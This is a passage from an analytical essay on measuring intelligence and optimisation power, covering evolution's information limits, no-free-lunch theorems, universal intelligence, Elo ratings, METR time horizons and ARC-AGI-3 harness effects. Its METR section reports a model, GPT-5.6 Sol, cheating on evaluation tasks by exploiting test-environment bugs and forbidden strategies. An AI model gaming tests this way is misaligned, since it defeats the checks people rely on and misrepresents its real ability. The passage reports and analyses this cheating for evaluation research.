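The gap between one bit and 1,000 is mostly a matter of how selection works. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare what a population becomes under selection with what it would become without it, and measure the difference as a KL divergence. They prove that

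information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the size of the population and *C* is the cost of selection. *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. To calculate *C*, one takes the base-2 logarithm of each parent's fitness relative to the population average, then averages over the parents of the next generation. If only the fitter half reproduces and its members do so equally, each has twice the average fitness, so *C* is one bit. For 1,000 asexual organisms the ceiling is then 1,000 bits, which is Goetz's figure.

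A population can fall far short of the ceiling. Suppose that in a population of 100, only the single carrier of a new gene version reproduces. The version takes over in one generation, which gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, so the gain is one bit per unit of cost. If the version gives only a slight advantage, the gain can approach 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is wasteful because much of its cost goes into spreading the version quickly, which doesn't affect where the population ends up. Weak selection achieves very little on any one gene, but it can act on thousands at once.

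This is why Hledík and colleagues find higher limits than Kimura and, later, Robert Worden. Kimura and Worden ignored the role of luck in which genes spread, and so missed how efficient weak selection can be. The physicist David MacKay also studied how information relates to fitness, and in important special cases his definition of genetic information agrees with theirs.

Mutation keeps destroying information, so selection is also needed to maintain it. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes each. Every gene had two versions, one of which gave a 1% advantage. Selection maintained 88 bits in total, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, and this required only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

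"One bit per generation" is therefore not a general speed limit, but the newer result still supports Yudkowsky's view that natural selection is inefficient. The most information selection can gain is proportional to the number of organisms. When half of an asexual population fails to reproduce, selection gains at most one bit for each organism that lived. An engineer can rule out half of the possible designs for a bridge with a calculation, without building any of them.

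One critic of this view objected that evolution is more than blind mutation and selection, because it has also improved its own search. It has produced sexual reproduction, pieces of DNA that move around the genome, and mutation rates that rise under stress, all of which may help populations find better variants. The simulations support the point about sex, since populations that couldn't shuffle their genes maintained less information at any given cost. Yudkowsky had also described sexual recombination as a change in the optimisation process itself.

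The objection is a good reason not to assign natural selection one fixed production function, because the function has changed over time. It is a weaker defence of natural selection's overall efficiency, because the 10⁴⁴ experiments include all those that took place after sexual reproduction evolved.

### Where the optimiser ends

Comparing optimisers with equal resources requires deciding which things are part of the optimiser and which are resources. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a vastly intelligent AI on a computer with sensors and electricity, but no internet connection, robot arm or contact with people. It can make plans but can't carry them out, so it scores zero.

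Yudkowsky could accept this because he distinguished the score from intelligence. Replying to a reader who asked about amputation, he said that people who lose their limbs become less powerful, but anyone who can still shape the world as they want without limbs must be very intelligent. On this view, limbs are resources, like tools and money, and intelligence is what someone can do with a given set of resources.

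It isn't always easy to separate an intelligence from its resources, even in a body. One proposal compares the signals a brain sends with the other signals it could have sent. If a person's arm doesn't move because of a damaged nerve, their score stays the same, since the brain can still send the same signals. But if the damage is in the brain, it has fewer signals to choose from, and the score can fall. Two people who are equally unable to move an arm may therefore get different scores. Tests of AI models raise a similar question about the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and attempts.

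Knowledge is also difficult to classify as either a resource or part of intelligence. Another reader imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein can because of something in his head, not his muscles or his status. We still wouldn't call him more intelligent. But if the password counts as a resource, it is hard to say why Einstein's knowledge of physics doesn't.

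The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made the same complaint about authority in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, he wrote, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, rather than from brilliant scheming. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

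The Stalin example is easy to answer if authority counts as a resource. Stalin had a state at his disposal, so the fair comparison is with what other people would have achieved in his position. The same answer works for wealth. One of Yudkowsky's readers described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since a person can buy a phone that clever engineers designed instead of designing one. In that case, the engineers do most of the optimisation.

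Comparing people by giving them equal resources works best when the resources can change hands. An experimenter could give two people the same amount of money and see what each does with it. Trust is harder to transfer because people place it in a particular person, and winning it may have taken much of that person's skill. Giving Einstein Stalin's office would not give him Stalin's allies. A comparison that starts after someone has gained power leaves out the ability they used to gain it. If it starts earlier, their power is part of the result rather than a resource.

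Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. A commenter replied that humans need authority to combine their different abilities, whereas thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's and pursue the same goals. The number of copies would depend on computing power, so buying more hardware would give the group more members as well as more resources.

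## Combining scores across many tasks

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires optimisation across domains, but a score on one task is weak evidence of ability at any other. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. People need memory and planning to play chess well, so a person's skill at chess is evidence of both, but Deep Blue's way of playing was useful only for similar board games.

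*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the later example of OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. It had also learned a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

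A fairer comparison would test each system on many tasks and average the results. Someone then has to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count.

### Counting every problem equally

If every possible problem gets the same weight, all search methods get the same combined score. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that any two methods have the same average performance over all possible problems.

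Igel's overview *No Free Lunch Theorems* uses an example with 16 problems, which we can picture as the 16 ways that four drawers can each hold a coin or be empty. One searcher opens the drawers from left to right. Another opens the leftmost drawer, then the one next to it if the first held a coin, or the rightmost if it was empty. After two drawers, each searcher has found two coins in 4 of the 16 arrangements, one coin in 8 and none in 4. Every other method gives the same result, because whatever a searcher has found so far, any unopened drawer holds a coin in half of the remaining arrangements.

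It follows that, on average, a method that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding the highest point than one that descends. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse on the rest.

The proof makes several assumptions. There are finitely many candidate solutions and possible values, as on a digital computer. The searcher learns about a problem only by trying solutions and seeing their values. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct tries, so repeating a solution doesn't count against a method. Performance depends on the values found, not on the time or computation spent finding them. Every problem has the same weight.

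The theorem assumes that optimisers learn by trial, so it doesn't cover those that already know what counts as good. On the panel of ten switches, a person who always chooses the same setting, such as all switches up, averages about 1.4 bits of optimisation power over all possible orderings of the settings. But someone who can read a description of the ordering scores ten bits every time.

Equal weighting is the easiest assumption to reject. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) cites a sharper version of the theorem. If every problem in a set counts equally, all methods have the same average score exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the values among the solutions always produces a problem in the set. The four arrangements with a single coin meet this condition, so no method is better than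 another at finding it. If there are instead always two coins in neighbouring drawers, shuffling can separate them, so the condition fails and some methods do better than others. Opening the second drawer first finds a coin in two of the three possible arrangements, while opening the leftmost drawer first does so in only one.

Wolpert and Macready agree that nobody in practice faces a uniform mix of problems, but they argue that this doesn't justify any particular method, because a searcher who doesn't know how the problems are structured could just as easily pick a method that does badly on them. An orderly world therefore favours an optimiser only if the optimiser's assumptions match the order that is there. Brains probably meet this condition, since natural selection fitted them to this world, but they might not meet it in a world with a different structure.

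Two methods can also have equal averages without being interchangeable, since one may beat the other by a wide margin on a few problems and lose only narrowly on many others.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter give simpler tasks more weight. They use the set-up of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses the number of heads, earning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

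Universal intelligence covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 for the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

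The measure of simplicity is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity *K*, in bits. The length of the shortest program depends on the *reference machine*, the abstract computer that runs it. Each extra bit halves the weight:

universal intelligence = the sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × the agent's expected total reward

Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and the machine fails in even the simplest other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by the evidence so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank,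 because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Weighting environments unequally avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, but the ranking of agents can then depend on the weights. Suppose an agent presses a button four times, choosing left or right each time, and earns 0.25 for each correct press. One policy always presses left, and another alternates, starting with left. The table shows what each policy earns in three environments, and the length of each environment's program on two reference machines.

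| Environment | What earns a reward | Always left | Alternating | Length on machine A | Length on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Pressing left | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Right | Pressing right | 0 | 0.5 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Switch | Changing buttons (the first press always counts) | 0.25 | 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

On machine A, the Left environment has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/8 each. Always pressing left scores ½ × 1 + ⅛ × 0 + ⅛ × 0.25 = 0.53, and alternating scores 0.44. On machine B, the Switch environment has the weight of 1/2. Always pressing left now scores 0.25 and alternating scores 0.63, so the ranking reverses although both policies behave as before.

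Legg and Hutter knew this could happen. As with the choice of programming language in Kosoy's score, changing the machine alters every length by at most a fixed amount, because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs. But in a weighted sum, a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

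### An approximate test

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so universal intelligence is a definition rather than a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) approximated it by generating random programs to serve as environments. If coin tosses determine each bit, a program with one more bit comes up half as often, so the sampling already gives shorter programs more weight.

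They wrote the programs in a variant of BF, a language with only eight symbols, and discarded those that ran for more than 1,000 steps between actions. An agent's score is its average reward on a scale from −100 to 100. They ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would score zero.

The agents were all fairly simple. One acted at random. Another, called Freq, ignored its observations and usually took the action with the best average reward so far. Three used versions of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning to predict its environment and simulating possible futures. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by the three Q-learning agents, Freq and the random agent, as Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials,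 all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5, made no qualitative difference.

The results show that the definition can produce a workable test, but they are weak evidence that it ranks minds correctly. All the variations were small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness call this a single data point, though they were somewhat reassured that it was the first machine they tried. The test also seems remote from what people care about. Programs with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, and by about 30 symbols many looked incomprehensible to the researchers.

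In a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the test's environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than humans. If so, the test favoured machines even though its mathematics was neutral.

### How far the reference machine can move a score

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky or malicious choice of reference machine can make the score almost meaningless. They take an AIXI built on one reference machine, find its first action, and define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Another reference machine can give this environment 99% of the total weight. With that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with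 a different action scores at least 0.99.

Conversely, any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, can score as close as one likes to the maximum under some choice of machine. This works if the machine gives most of the weight to an environment that stops all rewards as soon as the agent departs from the policy.

One reply is that such machines are unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree. But a natural machine is hard to define. Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

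Legg and Hutter had also suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness expect a very powerful agent such as AIXI to do well on any machine after practising. Practice seems a good answer to the environment that punishes one first action, because an agent that had seen a few examples would avoid that action. It helps less with limited agents, which may learn some kinds of environment more easily than others, so their ranking can still depend on which kind the machine favours.

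A more modest response is to accept that the score is relative and state the weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does this by defining an agent's intelligence relative to a chosen class of environments and set of weights. People can then dispute the choice openly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Someone who shares that objection could keep the rest of the formula and weight environments by how often they occur in real life, although these frequencies would be very hard to estimate.

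### An agent outside its world

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent and the environment only exchange signals. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that computes for a thousand years between moves scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately. Nothing in the environment can cut off the agent's power or overwrite its memory. Real optimisers are *embedded*, meaning they are part of the world they act on.

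Legg and Hutter deliberately left the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limits on computation are a basic fact, a definition doesn't need to include them. They add that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat with human abilities, and doubt that anyone would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

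The rat example is a good argument against Yudkowsky's original proposal to divide intelligence by resources. But a measure should still account for the time an agent spends thinking, because a rat that takes an hour to decide how to escape a cat will be caught first. Differences in computation also affect the test results. MC-AIXI used far more computation than the other agents, and its score rose when Legg and Veness let it search more, so its first place doesn't show that it would have won with the same amount of computation as the others.

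Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to state precisely how AIXI fails as an embedded agent and to prove that it does. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as what it perceives. In related work, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) covers settings where several agents learn at once, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) covers universal agents that don't first learn a model of their environment. Better theories of agents don't automatically produce a better score, because someone still has to decide how to weight the environments.

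### Learning efficiently from a human starting point

Chollet thinks that averaging skill over more tasks still fails to measure intelligence, because developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in the solution or giving it enough training data. He describes a program that stores an enormous number of situations, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without being able to handle anything much different from what it had seen. Likewise, if an engineer works out how to solve an IQ puzzle and writes the method down as code, the program's success reflects the engineer's intelligence rather than its own.

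He defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skills. What counts is how well a system turns its prior knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers anticipated. In simplified form:

intelligence = the average over a range of tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is hard when a task differs a lot from anything in the system's experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after playing it a hundred times and the other after a million, the faster learner is more intelligent. If the faster learner came with a book of winning openings, the book would have to count as prior knowledge.

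Chollet anchors his scale to humans partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem. No system can learn from data without making assumptions, so every intelligence suits some range of tasks better than others. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but are practically helpless in four. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, since a fit person can run, swim and climb but can't survive on Venus. Because no range of tasks is privileged, he proposes using the range that matters to humans, which is the only one people can meaningfully assess.

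A fair comparison also has to give the machine and the human the same starting point. Chollet wants a test to assume only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with. Following a theory from developmental psychology, he lists four kinds: knowledge of lasting, solid objects, of things that pursue goals, of how to compare and add small numbers, and of basic geometry. Such a test would exclude language and chess, and he designed his ARC tasks this way.

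Although the scale uses humans as its anchor, Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit. He thinks people may build systems that generalise better than humans or over a wider range.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Legg and Hutter had similarly asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may adapt faster but the adult can do more. An optimiser's current abilities often matter more for predicting its effect on the world than how it learned them, because a program that needed a million games to learn can still win the next one.

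### Scoring machines on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tie the scale more closely to humans. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, and each contributes up to 10% of the total. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's results on different tests correlate.

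The weights are explicit, and researchers can test a system without choosing a reference machine. But the scale stops at 100%, so it can measure how much of the human range a machine covers, but not how far the machine exceeds it. A system a thousand times better than people at maths still gets at most 10% for that domain. It is also unclear how to apply the scale to a population of beetles, which universal intelligence could in principle score if someone specified the population's actions and rewards.

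Grouping abilities by how they occur together in people is also risky when the test-taker isn't a person. Legg and Hutter warned that a machine might get a respectable IQ by combining separate programs for common test questions, yet be nearly useless otherwise. Chollet had advised against using psychologists' lists of abilities as a strict template, and wanted tests of flexibility to leave out acquired abilities such as reading and writing. His definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues both start from humans, but a system that knows a great deal and learns new things slowly would do much better on the Hendrycks list of ten abilities than under Chollet's definition.

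### More than one dimension

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions rather than a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which a person could not do.

José Hernández-Orallo, who works on measuring intelligence in humans, animals and machines, accepts that intelligence has several dimensions but still thinks it can be measured. He describes a system by a *cognitive profile*, which records how demanding a task the system can handle for each of several abilities. An average would hide these differences. Two systems with the same average can have opposite strengths, which matters to someone choosing one for a particular task, such as navigation.

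A single number works fairly well for people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Machines don't necessarily show the same pattern; a calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic but can't do other mental tasks. Kelly is therefore right that a general ranking of minds needs more justification than a ranking of people.

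His conclusion is too strong, though, because one system can be at least as good as another on every dimension and better on some. In the two-button example, a third policy learns from its rewards. It presses left first. If that earns nothing, it must be in the Right environment, so it presses right from then on. If the first press earns a reward, it tries right next. If that earns a reward too, it keeps alternating, and otherwise it goes back to pressing left. It earns 0.75 in both the Left and Right environments and 1 in the Switch environment. The alternating policy earns 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the learning policy ranks above it for any positive weights. It doesn't rank above always pressing left, which earns 1 in the Left environment. The result is a partial ordering, as it was for optimisers with different budgets.

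This kind of ranking is possible only for a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Whenever two policies behave differently, some environment rewards the weaker one for that difference. In the Left environment, the alternating policy finishes by pressing right and the learning policy by pressing left. An environment that looked the same as Left for three presses and then rewarded only right would favour the alternating policy.

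A claim that one mind exceeds another in every respect needs a list of the tasks that matter. People can usually leave out environments that exist only to punish a particular opponent. Other omissions are harder to justify, and a single task can prevent one mind from ranking above another. If finding buried acorns is on the list, a machine that beats people at everything else still doesn't rank above squirrels until it can find acorns too. The definition of superintelligence is less strict. It requires superiority only in virtually all domains of interest, so a machine could meet it without finding acorns, which interests few people.

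## Measured comparisons of humans and machines

Chess has long had a single scale for people and machines. The *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equally rated players each expect 0.5 points per game. A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent expects 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher expects 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result. With a typical multiplier of 10, a player who expected 0.76 gains 2.4 rating points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss. The formula uses only results, so it works equally well for a grandmaster and a program.

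Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014. The engine Stockfish 14 is rated 3,745 on a list cited in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, and engines have improved since then. If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak could expect about one draw in 72 games and no wins. The scales match only roughly, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other engines, but the gap is large enough to leave no doubt that Stockfish is stronger.

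### Chess strength as a function of computation

A chess engine's rating depends on its hardware and on how long it can run. In August 2020, *Measuring hardware overhang* examined how well Stockfish 8 would play with much less computation. *Hardware overhang* means computers are already powerful enough for a task, but programs can't yet take advantage of them.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a follow-up by the same author, reports that Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computation of an ordinary 1997 PC. It estimates that the program would drop to Kasparov's level on a 486, a type of home computer available in 1994. With a better program, a home computer might therefore have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him in 1997.

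The experiment's author acknowledged in the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang* that Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory, which favoured the engine because that much was almost unheard of on a 486. The result also doesn't apply to every modern engine, because those that rely on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware.

Matches between copies of an older chess engine, Houdini 3, show how strength grows with computation. Doubling the number of positions it could examine per move from about 4,000 to 8,000 added 280 rating points, while going from about 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Over the whole range, a thousandfold increase raised the engine's rating from about 1,600, the level of an ordinary club player, to 3,200, beyond any human. This is the sort of production function Hanson wanted, at least for one program and one input. It also means that whether Houdini 3 is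 better than people at chess depends on how many positions it can examine per move.

Computer chess has progressed partly through better programs and partly through faster machines. To separate the two effects, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes running an old and a new engine on both old and new hardware. The old engine would be the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship, and the new one a recent tournament-winning version of Stockfish. On the old hardware, the new engine would instead be whichever modern engine plays best with very little computation, because the strongest engine on a large machine may not be the strongest on a small one.

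Existing rating lists can't replace this experiment. The list with Stockfish 14 at the top also includes a 1997 version of Fritz, but only on old hardware, so the rating gap between them reflects progress in both hardware and software.

### Why Elo is not optimisation power

Elo ratings and optimisation power are both logarithmic, but Elo compares a player with other players, while optimisation power compares an outcome with a baseline. A gain of 120 Elo points is therefore not equivalent to one bit of optimisation power, even though it roughly doubles a player's odds.

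Suppose a program that picks legal moves at random has a rating of 400. If we ignore draws and trust the rating formula over such large gaps, the program beats a 1,600-rated player about once in 1,000 games and a 2,800-rated player about once in a million. With random moves as the baseline, beating the first player scores about 10 bits and beating the second about 20. The score for a win depends only on the opponent's strength, so it can't distinguish between engines that always beat the same opponent. Two engines rated 3,000 and 3,400 that always beat the 1,600-rated player get about 10 bits each, although the stronger one would take 91% of the points if they played each other.

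Elo distinguishes the two engines, but only because there are opponents strong enough to test them. A rating also has no meaning outside the group of players who produced it, and adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an AI model scored 1,271 to lead a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. In chess, 1,271 is a beginner's or casual player's rating, but the two ratings can't be compared because they come from different groups of players.

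A single rating can also hide how particular players fare against each other. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts that every game is even.

### Human working time as a unit

The research organisation METR measures AI models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. This measure doesn't require models to compete with anyone. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, records how consistently it finishes each one, and estimates its time horizon from the results. If a model completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any that take a day, its time horizon is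 about two hours.

eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that this isn't how long the model can keep running. A model might finish a two-hour task in five minutes or take all night, and its time horizon would be the same. Human time serves here as a measure of difficulty, which avoids having to find a baseline probability for a working piece of software. It ties the scale to people, though, since a task that is slow for a person may be easy for a machine. The scale also has no point that represents human performance, so a long time horizon doesn't by itself show that a model has overtaken anyone.

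In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
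|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest of these is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the second interval is more than five working years. The third figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. For comparison, METR had put the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

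The first and third results use the same attempts but different preference orderings. If a program checks the work and the ordering ranks every pass above every failure, an attempt that passes by cheating counts as a success. METR's usual ordering ranks that attempt with the failures. Suppose a random submission passes a task once in 1,024 times. An attempt that passes by cheating then scores ten bits under the pass-fail ordering and zero under METR's.

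By Yudkowsky's standards, a definition of intelligence shouldn't exclude creative shortcuts to what the optimiser wants. The tests don't establish what GPT-5.6 Sol wanted, if it wanted anything, so it's unclear whether his standards favour counting the cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The 11.3-hour figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to give the model a week's work, because they want the work done properly. The highest figure matters more to someone worried about what the model could get past an automatic check, though it only describes the checks in this test.

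Counting cheating as failure may also underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR therefore also looked at benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded from them that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's report, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

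### The same model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games and the successor to the ARC tasks that Chollet designed to test how efficiently a system learns. Players see a 64-by-64 grid and must work out the rules and the goal themselves. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark said it hoped the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn.

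An AI's ARC-AGI-3 score on each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the AI takes, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% on that level and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the squaring penalises programs that try everything, and that later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a level's score can't exceed 115%, so the total can't show how far a system surpasses the human baseline.

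Humans have solved every game, but that doesn't mean a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but an average below 100% is to be expected, because one person can solve a game that another gives up on. The human baseline has also varied. The Decoder reported at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 that it was the second-best of ten first-time players, while the foundation later described it as the median of the players who completed a level.

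In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

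| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

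The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison exaggerated the improvement between the models because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

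OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol in July. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted its oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

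The question is whether a model's memory is part of the optimiser or one of its resources. The Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard harness has the advantage of treating every model the same way, which helps when comparing companies. ARC Prize now reports both, although it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the simpler one.

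Some harnesses contribute much more than memory. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the first score probably reflects the builders' understanding of the game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He admits that different settings keep companies from competing on quite equal terms, but accepts this if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

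Later models still show the gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation released in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini depends on the harness. It is 20.5 points with one and 2.5 points with the other.

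### Actions, money and energy

The two ways of running Astra are closer to each other in cost than either is to a human player. *Schema* (2026) reports that the foundation used a set of 55 games. If Astra played each of them once, its best runs cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $342 in the Adapter.

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. A tester who completed all nine would have cost $17.78 per completed game, and one who completed half of them $30.56. Astra in the Adapter completed nearly every game, so it cost between 11 and 19 times as much per completed game.

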